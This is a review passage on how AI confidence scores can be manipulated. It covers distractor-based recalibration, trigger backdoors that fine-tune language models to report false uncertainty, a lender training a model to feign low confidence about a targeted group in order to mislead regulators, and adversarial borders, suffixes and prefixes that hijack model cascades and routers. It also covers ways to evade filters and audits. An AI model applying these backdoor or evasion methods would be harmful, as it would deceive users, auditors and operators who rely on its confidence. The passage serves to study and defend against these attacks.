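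Rounding the score probably gives an attacker only slightly less information than showing it exactly. Rounding to the nearest ten points would hide a fall from 88% to 86%, but a fall from 86% to 84% would show up as a drop from 90% to 80%. An attacker could also make several small edits before checking for a change. Formento and colleagues needed only five levels of confidence because they combined many guesses. Obadinma and Zhu found that their attacks worked about as well when the models chose from a rating scale instead of giving a percentage. Neither experiment compared exact and rounded scores under the same attack, so nobody has measured how many extra queries an attacker would need if scores were rounded.

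Whether to hide the confidence score depends on who uses it. An insurer can keep the score internal without losing anything, because claimants don't need it. A doctor deciding how far to trust an answer does need it, and would lose a warning if the developer hid it. Rounding the score would deprive the doctor of little useful information, because stated confidence is rarely accurate to within a few points, but it offers only weak protection. If a decision model's main product is a probability, hiding it from the customer would defeat the purpose.

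### Using distractions to correct confidence

If answers that change easily are more likely to be wrong, an operator can disturb the prompt and use the model's response to correct its confidence. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) does this with distractors, which are misleading additions that favour an option the model did not choose. A distractor may claim that an authority supports another answer, ask whether another answer could be right, or add a misleading remark to the material in the question.

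CaliDist first records the model's answer and its confidence p. It then asks the question again with k distractors, usually one for each other option, and records each new answer and its confidence pⱼ. Two numbers describe the reaction:

μ = (1/k) Σⱼ dⱼ · pⱼ

δ = | p − average of pⱼ |

Here dⱼ is 1 if distractor j changed the answer and 0 if it did not. So μ is high when the model often switches to another answer with confidence, and δ is high when its confidence shifts. CaliDist combines them into a reliability score:

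λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model chooses one of three options at 95% confidence. If it keeps its answer under both distractors, at 93% and 91%, then μ is 0, δ is 0.03 and λ is about 33. If one distractor changes the answer, at 80%, and the model keeps its answer under the other, at 90%, then μ is 0.4, δ is 0.10 and λ is 6.

CaliDist rescales λ to run from 0 to 10 and multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1:

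corrected confidence = p / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α)))

The operator fits α and β to about 200 labelled questions from the same task. The model's answer never changes, so its accuracy stays the same.

Jawad and Caragea found that accuracy was often above 80–90% for answers with a μ of 0.2 or less, and fell sharply as μ rose. In Okutomi's test, by contrast, small random changes did not expose confident errors. Distractors may be a better test than random changes because a distractor is an argument for a particular wrong answer, but the two experiments also used different models and questions.

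The table gives the average ECE before and after correction, in points. The ranges cover the three kinds of distractor.

| Model | Source of confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Token probabilities | 15.2 | 4.1–4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Token probabilities | 26.3 | 3.8–5.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Token probabilities | 20.6 | 2.8–4.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Token probabilities | 17.5 | 4.3–5.1 |
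| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated | 18.0 | 9.5–10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated | 14.8 | 6.3–8.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Stated | 11.9 | 10.9–12.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stated | 12.7 | 12.3–13.0 |

Overall, the paper reports a reduction in ECE from 23 points to 7. For stated confidence, the reduction was smaller in the two open models and almost zero in the two closed ones, whose customers are the most likely to need the method. Jawad and Caragea say that the method lowered the ECE of the open models' stated confidence in every setting, but their results include small increases, such as from 3.2 to 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B on one set.

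The formula for λ may be one reason for the weaker results. Models tend to state round numbers, so their stated confidence may not change, and δ can be exactly zero. If one of two distractors changes an answer while the model says 90% every time, μ is 0.45, and with ε at 10⁻¹⁰, the paper's example value, λ is 5.5 billion. If neither distractor changes the answer but average confidence falls by one point, λ is only 100, so the less stable answer gets a far higher reliability score.

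CaliDist also can't correct underconfidence, because it never multiplies a confidence score by more than 1. On one set of questions, Gemini's stated confidence had an ECE of 22.6 points both before correction and after correction with every kind of distractor. Gemini's results with token probabilities suggest that it got about 90% of those questions right, so overconfidence could account for only about 10 of the 22.6 points.

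Part of the improvement with token probabilities may come from the 200 labelled questions rather than the distractors. Jawad and Caragea fitted isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method, to the same labels and compared it with CaliDist on Llama-3.1-8B. On one task, ECE was 2.8 points with CaliDist and 3.3 with isotonic regression. On another, it was 4.3 points with isotonic regression, while the paper reports 2.5 for CaliDist in this comparison and 7.0 in its main results.

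The ranking of answers is better evidence that the distractors help, because multiplying every score by the same factor would not change the ranking. On four sets of questions, CaliDist raised the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78. It needed three queries for a question with three options and ten for a question with ten, fewer than checking agreement among 15 samples.

None of these tests involved an adversary. A model that makes the same mistake every time may also repeat it when distracted, and CaliDist would then reduce its confidence only a little. An attacker who could see the corrected score could search for such errors, or use the score to guide edits to the input, as Formento and colleagues did. The operator would have to run several queries for each attempt instead of one.

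## Models altered so that their confidence misleads on chosen inputs

Someone who can change the model itself can train it so that its confidence is wrong on inputs of their choice and normal everywhere else. They then don't have to edit each input or search for errors. The adversary might be an outsider who publishes a doctored copy of an open model, or the company that runs the service.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

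*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A developer fine-tunes (trains further) a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. An attacker puts a short phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", at the start of some training examples and changes their answers to agree with the user. When a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the finished model answers Quito if the question begins with the phrase and Lima otherwise. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

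Research on backdoors has mostly dealt with changing a model's answers. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), for instance, trained models to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company whenever a trigger appeared. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack worked 95% of the time on Llama 3.1, 100% on Mistral and 44% on Qwen2.5. A user can catch an error like that by checking the answer. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tried to change only the model's confidence. As far as the researchers knew, they were the first to build such a backdoor into a language model.

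### Flattening the probabilities

Their attacker has a copy of a trained model but doesn't know how its developer trained it. The attacker collects 2,000 multiple-choice questions, records the model's own answer to each, and fine-tunes the model on a mixture in which half the questions contain the trigger. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = λ · D(u ‖ p) + cross-entropy

The cross-entropy term penalises the model for giving low probability to the answer it originally chose. The other term applies to questions with the trigger, and λ sets its weight. Here p is the model's probabilities for the options, u is the set of probabilities that the attacker wants, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart they are:

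D(u ‖ p) = Σₖ uₖ · ln(uₖ / pₖ)

It is zero only when the two match. Zeng and colleagues describe u as uniform, but a uniform distribution has no top answer. Their code gives slightly more probability to the answer they wanted to keep than to the others.

Take a hypothetical question with four options:

| Option | Model's probability without the trigger | Attacker's target with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
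| A | 2% | 24% |
| B | 94% | 28% |
| C | 3% | 24% |
| D | 1% | 24% |

Before fine-tuning, the trigger has no effect, so the model gives the probabilities in the middle column with or without it, and their divergence from the target is 1.52. Fine-tuning brings this divergence towards zero on triggered questions by moving probability from B to the other options. The model still answers B, but its confidence drops from 94% to 28%. A confidence gate with an 80% threshold would accept the answer if the trigger is absent and send it to a clerk if the trigger is present.

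Zeng and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger: a short string placed just before the final "Answer:", the replacement of "Answer:" with "The answer is", and instructions rewritten by GPT-4 in Shakespearean style. They attacked four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The training questions covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue. In the main test, the models chose the best summary of a document, a task not included in the fine-tuning. A second test used medical licensing questions, which had four options instead of six.

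The researchers counted a success whenever the model was more uncertain with the trigger than without it. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even, and by the number of options in a set built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They reported the lower of the two success rates. These are the results for the short string:

| Model | Accuracy on summaries, without → with trigger | Success on summaries | Success when asked to reason step by step | Accuracy on medical questions, without → with trigger | Success on medical questions |
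|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.6% → 64.2% | 100% | 100% | 62.8% → 59.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.0% → 53.2% | 100% | 100% | 63.8% → 49.0% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 63.4% | 100% | 76.8% | 46.5% → 44.4% | 57.2% |
| Yi-34B | 73.8% → 76.8% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 60.9% → 57.3% | 93.5% |

The attack sometimes changed the answer. Mistral's accuracy on summaries fell by 11 points, so at least 11% of its answers changed, and Qwen's accuracy on medical questions fell by 15 points. The other two triggers changed accuracy on summaries by at most 2 points and succeeded 94–100% of the time.

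The success rates also don't measure the size of the effect, because any rise in uncertainty counts as a success, however small. A meaningless phrase that raised or lowered uncertainty at random would succeed about half the time, so Mistral's 57% on medical questions may be little better than chance. A rate of 100% can't be luck, but it doesn't show whether confidence fell far enough to drop below a system's threshold.

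The same caution applies to the defences, which the researchers tried only on Mistral. Fine-tuning the model on another 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%, probably because training on clean questions does little to change the model's response to a trigger. ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a text improbable according to another language model, reduced the rate to 98%. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%, but the effect itself could have shrunk a lot or hardly at all.

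Zeng and colleagues only lowered confidence, and only on multiple-choice questions. The same loss could also be used with a target that puts 97% on whatever the model answers. This would be more dangerous, because the model's wrong answers would then pass a check that accepts only confident answers. There has been little follow-up. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) still refer to "a small body of work" on manipulating apparent uncertainty. They cite three papers, the one by Zeng and colleagues and two in which Obadinma and colleagues changed only the input.

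### Why a clean calibration test misses the change

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) treats evading standard evaluation as part of the attacker's goal. Test questions without the trigger can't reveal the change to the model, and a few that happen to contain it would barely affect the expected calibration error (ECE). For example, if 10 of 10,000 test questions contained the trigger and the model's confidence on those ten were 45 points too low, they would add about 0.05 points to the ECE.

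A tester could try to guess the trigger, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word phrases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* instead looks for the phrase in the fine-tuned parameters, but customers of a closed model can't inspect those. A trigger such as "The answer is" is easier to find, because a tester who tried several common prompt formats might well use it, although honest users might also type it and get distorted confidence.

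### A provider that makes its own model unsure

A company that runs its own model can use a customer's own details as the trigger instead of a secret phrase. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. It trains its model to report low confidence about these applicants, then cites that low confidence as a reason to put them through a slow and demanding review. Regulators see fewer refusals and find nothing wrong with the model's accuracy, since its predictions about these applicants are as good as before.

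The researchers call their version of this training Mirage. The provider trains and calibrates an ordinary classifier, then fine-tunes it with two different losses. For people outside the targeted group it uses ordinary cross-entropy. For people inside the group it uses a KL divergence, as Zeng and colleagues did, to pull the probabilities towards a target. With C possible labels, the target gives the true label a probability of

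ε + (1 − ε) / C

and every other label (1 − ε) / C. The provider chooses ε, which is the true label's lead over the others. For a loan that the applicant will either repay or not, ε = 0.2 gives a target of 60% to 40%. The prediction is still right, but a gate with a threshold of 70% rejects it.

The provider can't do without that lead. When Rabanser and colleagues set ε to zero on a collection of photographs, accuracy on the targeted images fell from 92% to 6%, which any accuracy audit would notice. With ε between 0.1 and 0.2, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on all five datasets they tried:

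| Task and targeted group | Group's share of the data | Accuracy in the group, before → after | ECE in points, before → after | Gap in the targeted confidence bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points; a rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 100% → 100% | 3.3 → 9.1 | 37.2 points |
| Photographs; willows, within the category of trees | 1.0% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58.5 points |
| Age from a face; white men | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 32.9 points |
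| Loan repayment; under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11.4 points |
| Income above $50,000; married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9.2 points |

The willow result suggests that the attack also affected images outside the targeted region. An image whose confidence changes leaves one bin and joins another, and each of these two steps can shift the ECE by at most 1/N, where N is the number of images. Changing the confidence of 1% of the images can therefore add at most 2 percentage points. The ECE rose by almost 12, so the fine-tuning must have changed confidence on many other images. Rabanser and colleagues note that a neural network's outputs vary smoothly, so inputs just outside the targeted region also lose some confidence.

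A more careful provider could leave less evidence by altering the model's confidence only on the chosen inputs. The researchers prove that this is possible by adding neurons that detect whether an input's features fall within chosen ranges and, if they do, add fixed amounts to the network's raw scores. Outputs on all other inputs stay exactly the same. The researchers consider this construction cumbersome because finer control over confidence takes more neurons.

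### Proving calibration without revealing the model

An auditor can look for this kind of tampering with a calibration test, because the model's confidence in the targeted group is far below its accuracy. The lender may refuse to hand over its model, however, and if it runs the test itself it could invent the scores. Rabanser and colleagues' answer, also called Confidential Guardian, is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It has three steps:

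1. The lender commits to its model, which works like sealing it in an envelope so that nobody can swap it later. For each example in a reference set, the lender proves that the prediction and the confidence came from the committed model.
2. It proves which confidence bin each prediction belongs to. The procedure keeps hidden totals of the predictions, the confidence and the correct predictions in every bin.
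3. It proves that the gap between accuracy and average confidence is below a public limit, α, in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Checking every bin is much stricter than checking the average. Suppose the lender targets 200 of 10,000 applicants, so that the model reports 60% confidence on them but is right for 94% of them. If nobody else falls in that bin, the group adds only 0.02 × 34 = 0.68 points to the ECE, but the bin's gap is 34 points.

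Other applicants in the same bin can hide the gap. The loan experiment had almost the same figures, a target of 60% and an accuracy of 94%, yet the measured gap was only 11 points, presumably because other people shared the bin. A dishonest lender could arrange this. Suppose its model also reports 60% confidence for 800 doubtful cases in which it is right only 51.5% of the time. The bin then holds 188 + 412 = 600 correct predictions out of 1,000, so its gap is zero and the model passes. As with the tax helpline, the average hides two opposite errors, here too little confidence in 200 cases and too much in the other 800. An auditor who suspects that the lender is targeting a particular group can avoid this problem by running the proof on that group alone.

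Choosing α is also difficult. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 1 to 3 points. Both of their image classifiers would have failed at 3 points before anyone tampered with them. The altered loan and income models would have passed if the auditor had looked only at the average. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate and doesn't prove intent, as the researchers say.

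The proof covers only the examples in the reference set. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from that set, the tampering became harder to detect. For the same reason, a model with Zeng and colleagues' backdoor could pass if no example in the reference set contained the trigger.

A provider that sees the reference set in advance can also tailor its model to that set. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. Cryptography did not prevent this, because the proof of the audit result was genuine. Luck and colleagues attacked proofs of accuracy, fairness and privacy, not calibration, but Confidential Guardian's standard version also uses a reference set that both the provider and the auditor can see. Luck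 and colleagues propose auditing on data that is independent of the model and its training data. For example, the auditor could draw the examples after the provider has committed to its model.

After the audit, the lender still has to prove that each applicant's score came from the committed model. Otherwise, it could pass the audit with one model and use another on its customers. These proofs take much longer for large models than for small ones. At the published rate of 0.42 seconds per example on a laptop, checking the loan model on its 9,000 reference cases takes about an hour. The face classifier needs an estimated 333 seconds per example, or 18 days for its 4,741 faces, though an auditor could shorten this by using fewer faces or more computers. None of the experiments used a language model, and the smallest language models that Zeng and colleagues attacked have nearly 300 times as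 many parameters as the face classifier.

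## Systems that use confidence to decide which model answers

Rabanser and colleagues imagined a lender that used low confidence to send applicants to a slow review. Companies that run language models use low confidence for a more ordinary purpose, to decide when a question needs a more expensive model.

In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question first. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, a stronger and more expensive model answers the question. A cascade is therefore a confidence gate that sends low-confidence cases to another model instead of to a person. A router is a small program that predicts how hard a question is and picks one model to answer it. The router chooses before any model has answered, so it can't use a model's confidence in its answer.

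### What an attacker can do to the bill and the answers

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per question and a strong one costs 20 cents. A company puts 1,000 questions through a cascade, and the threshold sends 300 of them to the strong model. The cheap model is right about 665 of the 700 questions it keeps, and would have been right about 150 of the other 300. The strong model is right about 240 of those 300, and would have been right about 679 of the 700. An attacker can move the cheap model's confidence in either direction:

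| | Questions sent to the strong model | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, no attack | 300 | $70 | 90.5% |
| Strong model alone | 1,000 | $200 | 91.9% |
| Confidence lowered on every question | 1,000 | $210 | 91.9% |
| Confidence raised on every question | 0 | $10 | 81.5% |
| Confidence raised on the 150 deferred questions that the cheap model gets wrong | 150 | $40 | 81.5% at most |

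If the cheap model costs c per question, the strong one costs C, and the cascade defers a share d of the questions, the average cost is

c + d · C

The cascade stops saving money once it sends more than 95% of questions to the strong model (d > 1 − c/C). When the attacker lowers the cheap model's confidence on every question, the company pays $10 more than if it had used only the strong model, because it also pays for 1,000 discarded answers from the cheap one. Users get slightly better answers, so the attacker may be a customer who wants the strong model at the cheap model's price.

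Raising the cheap model's confidence keeps questions it answers wrongly from reaching the strong model. It also lowers the bill, so a company that monitors only its costs would see an improvement. The company gets the worst value in the last row, where the strong model receives only questions that the cheap model had already answered correctly. It pays $40 for accuracy that the cheap model could have provided for $10.

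### A border that makes the cheap model unsure

In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to lower the confidence of cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about them. Their attacker can use the cheap model's parameters, but doesn't know which confidence score the cascade uses or where its threshold is. The attacker also wants the strong model to answer well, so the edit can't spoil the picture.

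The attack shrinks the picture and surrounds it with a patterned border. On an image 448 pixels square, the border is 16 pixels wide and covers about 14% of the area. The attacker calculates the pattern once and can then put it around any picture.

To find the pattern, a program first records the cheap model's answers to a set of ordinary pictures, along with the raw scores behind each token. It divides these scores by a temperature of 3 or 4, which evens out the probabilities without changing their order. At a temperature of 3, for example, probabilities of 94%, 3%, 2% and 1% become about 55%, 17%, 15% and 12%. The program then adjusts the border to minimise

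loss = average of D(qₜ ‖ pₜ) over all pictures and tokens

Here qₜ is the flattened set of probabilities for token t, pₜ is the model's probabilities when the picture has the border, and D is the KL divergence that Zeng and colleagues used in their backdoor. The formula contains no confidence score, but flatter probabilities make the chosen answer less probable and make repeated answers differ more, so the attack can lower several scores at once.

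Liu and colleagues tested three scores, all of which measure the cheap model's own confidence. These are the averages on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, without and with the border:

| Confidence score | Gemma4-E2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Average (geometric) probability of all tokens | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
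| Shared wording among five samples | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

The last score includes each sample's perfect match with itself, so it can't fall below 0.20. Qwen's score of 0.24 means its samples had almost no words in common.

The cascades sent nearly every attacked question to the strong model, even at thresholds that would defer only 10% of ordinary questions. At the prices in the example, that would raise the average cost from 3 cents to almost 21 cents. Blurring the pictures had little effect on deferral, and asking the model to argue against its first choice had a moderate effect.

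An average probability of 4% suggests that the border not only shifted the cheap model's confidence but probably also stopped it from giving sensible answers. The score is the probability of the model's most likely token, so the four letters on a four-option question would together have had a probability of about 16% at most. The loss of sensible answers doesn't matter to the attacker, because the cascade discards the cheap model's answers. An operator might catch the attack by flagging scores far below those of ordinary pictures, but an attacker who expected this could use a weaker pattern.

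The strong models could still read the pictures. The table shows the accuracy of cascades that used the answer's probability as their score and deferred 10% of ordinary questions:

| Cheap model and questions | No attack | Attack, strong model from the same family | Attack, strong model from the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemma, MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
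| Gemma, ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen, MMBench | 80.2% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, MMMU | 42.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 88.4% | 94.9% | 87.6% |

The attacker got better answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The paper claims an improvement in every case, but the last figure in the table doesn't show one.

A border calculated on MMBench also worked almost as well on the other two sets of questions. These tests changed the questions or the strong model but kept the same cheap model, so they don't show whether a border calculated for one cheap model would work on another. An attacker without a copy of the target system's cheap model would need it to.

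Liu and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning the pictures. Reducing the number of colours did little, and random noise weakened the attack only when the cascade deferred few ordinary questions. JPEG compression helped most but did not bring deferral back to normal. Cropping the edges would remove the border, but the attacker could spread the pattern over the whole picture instead. On MMBench, that version still raised Gemma's accuracy from 74% to 86%, so the attacker kept most of the benefit.

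### Keeping the wrong answers and passing on the right ones

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked text cascades in both directions. In these cascades, a separate small language model, the scorer, reads the question and the cheap model's answer and decides whether to accept the answer. Its verdict takes the place of the cheap model's own confidence, so the attacker has to fool the scorer instead. The design comes from FrugalGPT, an early cascade whose developers reported savings of up to 98.3%.

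The attacker adds meaningless text to the end of the question, two tokens at a time. A search picks two tokens that push the cheap model towards a wrong answer, then two that change the scorer's decision, and repeats. The cheap model also reads the tokens meant for the scorer, which could accidentally correct its answer. The search therefore gives priority to tokens that keep the wrong answer unchanged, then to tokens that replace it with another wrong answer.

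The attacker also chooses p, the target share of wrong answers sent to the strong model. With p = 0, the attacker tries to keep wrong answers with the cheap model and send right ones to the strong model, as in the last row of the cost example. With p = 1, the attacker tries to send everything to the strong model. In the main tests, the attacker knew the correct answers and had the parameters of the cheap model and the scorer.

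The table gives results for a cascade of GPT-2, a BERT scorer and Phi-3-medium. The cascade classified 200 headlines about gold prices and 200 news articles. Cost is in units based on the number of tokens and the size of each model.

| | Gold headlines: accuracy | Cost | News articles: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, no attack | 78.0% | 13.4 | 78.0% | 17.4 |
| Strong model alone, no attack | 76.0% | 25.2 | 78.5% | 26.7 |
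| Random tokens added | 69.5% | 16.8 | 69.5% | 21.4 |
| Attack with p = 0 | 23.0% | 7.3 | 19.5% | 5.8 |
| Attack with p = 1 | 63.0% | 22.5 | 70.5% | 24.2 |

On the headlines, the cascade normally cost 47% less than the strong model alone. The attack with p = 1 cut that saving to 11%. It also lowered accuracy, because the added text confused the strong model too. This attack would suit someone who wants to increase the company's bill, but not a customer who wants better answers.

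With p = 0, the attack damaged the cascade much more than it damaged the strong model. In another set of results for the same cascade, the attack reduced the strong model's accuracy from 76% to 63%, the cheap model's from 48% to 16%, and the cascade's from 78% to 21%. The scorer's share of right decisions fell from 86.5% to 18%. If the scorer had accepted a random half of the answers, the cascade would have been right on about 40% of the questions. It did worse because the attack made the scorer accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. When Sun and colleagues used the same added text on a three-stage cascade, its accuracy fell to 13%, lower than that of its weakest model.

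The text had a smaller effect on cascades built from commercial models, which the attacker could not inspect:

| Cheap and strong model | Cascade accuracy | Cheap model alone | Strong model alone | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% → 76.0% | 82.5% → 75.0% | 94.5% → 87.0% | $0.52 → $0.44 |
| Grok 3 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0% → 74.5% | 81.5% → 71.0% | 94.0% → 88.0% | $0.38 → $0.21 |
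| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% → 75.5% | 80.0% → 72.0% | 92.0% → 89.0% | $0.19 → $0.14 |

In all three, the strong model made the attacked cascade at most 4 points more accurate than the cheap model. Sun and colleagues say these attacks raise costs, but by their own figures, costs fell.

They also work out how many extra errors a cascade makes compared with its strong model. For two models, the difference in error rate is

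s · (e_cheap − e_strong)

where s is the share of questions that the cheap model keeps, and the two error rates are for those questions only. In the cost example this is 0.7 × (5% − 3%) = 1.4 points. An attacker can increase s, or arrange for the cheap model to keep questions on which it does much worse than the strong one.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a cascade is inherently more error-prone than its strong model. This assumes, usually reasonably, that the strong model would do better on the questions that the cheap model keeps. The assumption failed on the gold headlines, where the cascade was right 78% of the time without an attack and the strong model 76%. The difference is only four questions, but it shows that a cascade need not lose accuracy in normal use. The damage measured under attack is therefore better evidence of the danger than the general argument that cascades make more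 errors.

None of the tested defences restored normal performance. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the added text raised accuracy on the headlines from 23% to 29% under the attack with p = 0. Filters that cut suspicious words from the end of the question raised it to between 41.5% and 50%. The strictest filter stopped 79% of these attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of ordinary questions.

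### Making a question look hard to a router

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked the score that a router gives a question before any model answers it. The router does not use the models' confidence in their answers, so the results are not evidence about that confidence, and better calibrated models would not stop the attack.

The attacker puts a short string of tokens in front of the question. To find it, a program starts with a row of exclamation marks, picks a position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there, and keeps whichever string gets the highest score. It repeats this up to 100 times. The program can run the search without a question, and the resulting string works on most questions. On one graphics processor, the average search took 6 to 31 minutes, depending on the router. Just telling the router that a question was complex did not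 work.

Shafran and colleagues tested four open routers that chose between a strong model, a version of GPT-4, and a weak one, Mixtral 8x7B. The routers' thresholds were meant to send about half of all questions to the strong model. The ranges below cover the four routers.

| Questions | Share sent to the strong model | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | 57–81% → 88–100% | 8.9–9.2 → 9.1–9.3 out of 10 |
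| General knowledge | 43–53% → 90–100% | 76–78% → 81–84% correct |
| School mathematics | 52–56% → 97–100% | 62–68% → 85–90% correct |

The meaningless prefix had little effect on the strong model's answers, so the attacker got the full benefit of the better model. That benefit depends on how much better the strong model is. When a small Llama model served as the strong one, it was barely better than Mixtral at general knowledge, and rerouting hardly changed accuracy there, though the operator would still have paid for the more expensive model.

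An attacker without access to the target router can create the string using a different router. On general knowledge questions, this shifted between 16% and 82% of the questions that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one, depending on the two routers. With access to the target router, the attacker shifted 78–100%.

The researchers also tried their 40 strings on commercial routers in 2024. On Unify, the strings moved 79–91% of the questions meant for the weak model to the strong one, which raised the cost by a factor of 1.7. NotDiamond already sent 82% of ordinary questions to the strong model, and the strings moved only 15–21% of the rest. On OpenRouter, nine of the strings sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, while the others had no effect.

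At the prices in the cost example, a completely successful attack on a router would cost the company 20 cents per question plus the small cost of running the router. The same attack on a cascade would cost 21 cents, because the cheap model answers every question first.

An attacker can evade a filter for improbable text by using strings about as probable as normal text. For one router, the filter at first caught 97% of the altered mathematics questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. After Shafran and colleagues changed the search to favour more probable strings, it caught none of the altered questions in that test. The new strings were somewhat less effective, rerouting 51–100% of the questions meant for the weak model, compared with 73–100% before.

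One proposed defence is to watch for users whose questions go to the strong model unusually often and give them a stricter threshold. An attacker with one account would then gain less from the attack. However, the defence would also penalise people who ask hard questions, and an attacker could avoid it by opening a new account for each question.

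## Decision models sold on their calibrated confidence

The gates and cascades described so far mostly rely on the confidence of models built to write text or label pictures. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns only decisions with probabilities attached and writes no text. TypeSafe trained Jev for calibration and encourages customers to let software act on its answers. An attacker who can make Jev confidently wrong can therefore trigger an action that nobody checks.

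### Probabilities instead of text

Jev is a typed decision model. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines this as a model that takes some material, such as a customer's message, along with one or more questions and a fixed list of possible answers to each, and returns a probability for every answer. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it accepts a new list with every request. Jev takes three types of question: a Choice among named options, a Score on an ordered scale, and a yes-or-no question that TypeSafe calls a Noul.

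Tang and Zheng reviewed the first 28 papers on these models, all from the nine days after Jev's release. They report that TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens and claims response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but has not published the model's design, training data or reward.

OpenAI and Microsoft offer similar products. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1 alongside two versions of Jev. The paper describes calibration as a training goal only for Jev, though the other two models were nearly as well calibrated on ordinary tasks.

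*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) quotes TypeSafe's documentation as saying that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". The documentation adds that such rates describe groups of predictions and guarantee nothing about a single answer. It also shows customers how to build a confidence gate. In a banking example described in *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026), the software approves a transfer when Jev's confidence is above 0.9 and sends the case to a person when it is below 0.5.

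The number that Jev labels "confidence" is not the probability of its answer. Brom gives the formula:

rescaled confidence = (k · p − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options and p is the highest probability. A pure guess scores 0 and certainty scores 1. A rescaled confidence of 0.8 means a probability of 90% when there are two options and 85% when there are four. An operator who reads it as 80% therefore has a stricter gate than intended. Jev returns the rescaled confidence for Choice and Score questions. For a yes-or-no question it returns only the probability of "yes".

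### Calibration on ordinary inputs

Brom tested Jev 1.13 on 1,000 short voice assistant requests in Portuguese and 1,000 in English, asking it to pick the purpose of each from five options. It was right 94.7% of the time in Portuguese and 96.2% in English, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 2 points in both. Its confidence also ranked answers well, with AUROCs of 0.91 in Portuguese and 0.89 in English.

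Brom then tested the statement about 100%. Jev gave a probability of 1.00 to 728 of its Portuguese answers, and 724 of those were correct. In English, 776 of 780 were correct. TypeSafe's statement is therefore false if taken literally. But Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 covers everything from 99.5% upward, and four errors in more than 700 answers per language are consistent with that. No threshold could separate these errors from the correct answers, because all of them scored 1.00.

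Calibration was less reliable on other tasks. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which Jev looked for signs of misbehaviour by AI systems. The ECE was 4.7 points when the researchers pooled several benchmarks, but the median for a single benchmark was 16.8 points. As with the tax helpline, errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. In a study of road crash reports, Jev's probabilities implied that the features it was looking for appeared in 4.8% of cases, while human readers found them in 2.7%.

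A threshold may also fail when the language changes. Brom set one on English requests so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. That threshold reliably met the target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional varieties.

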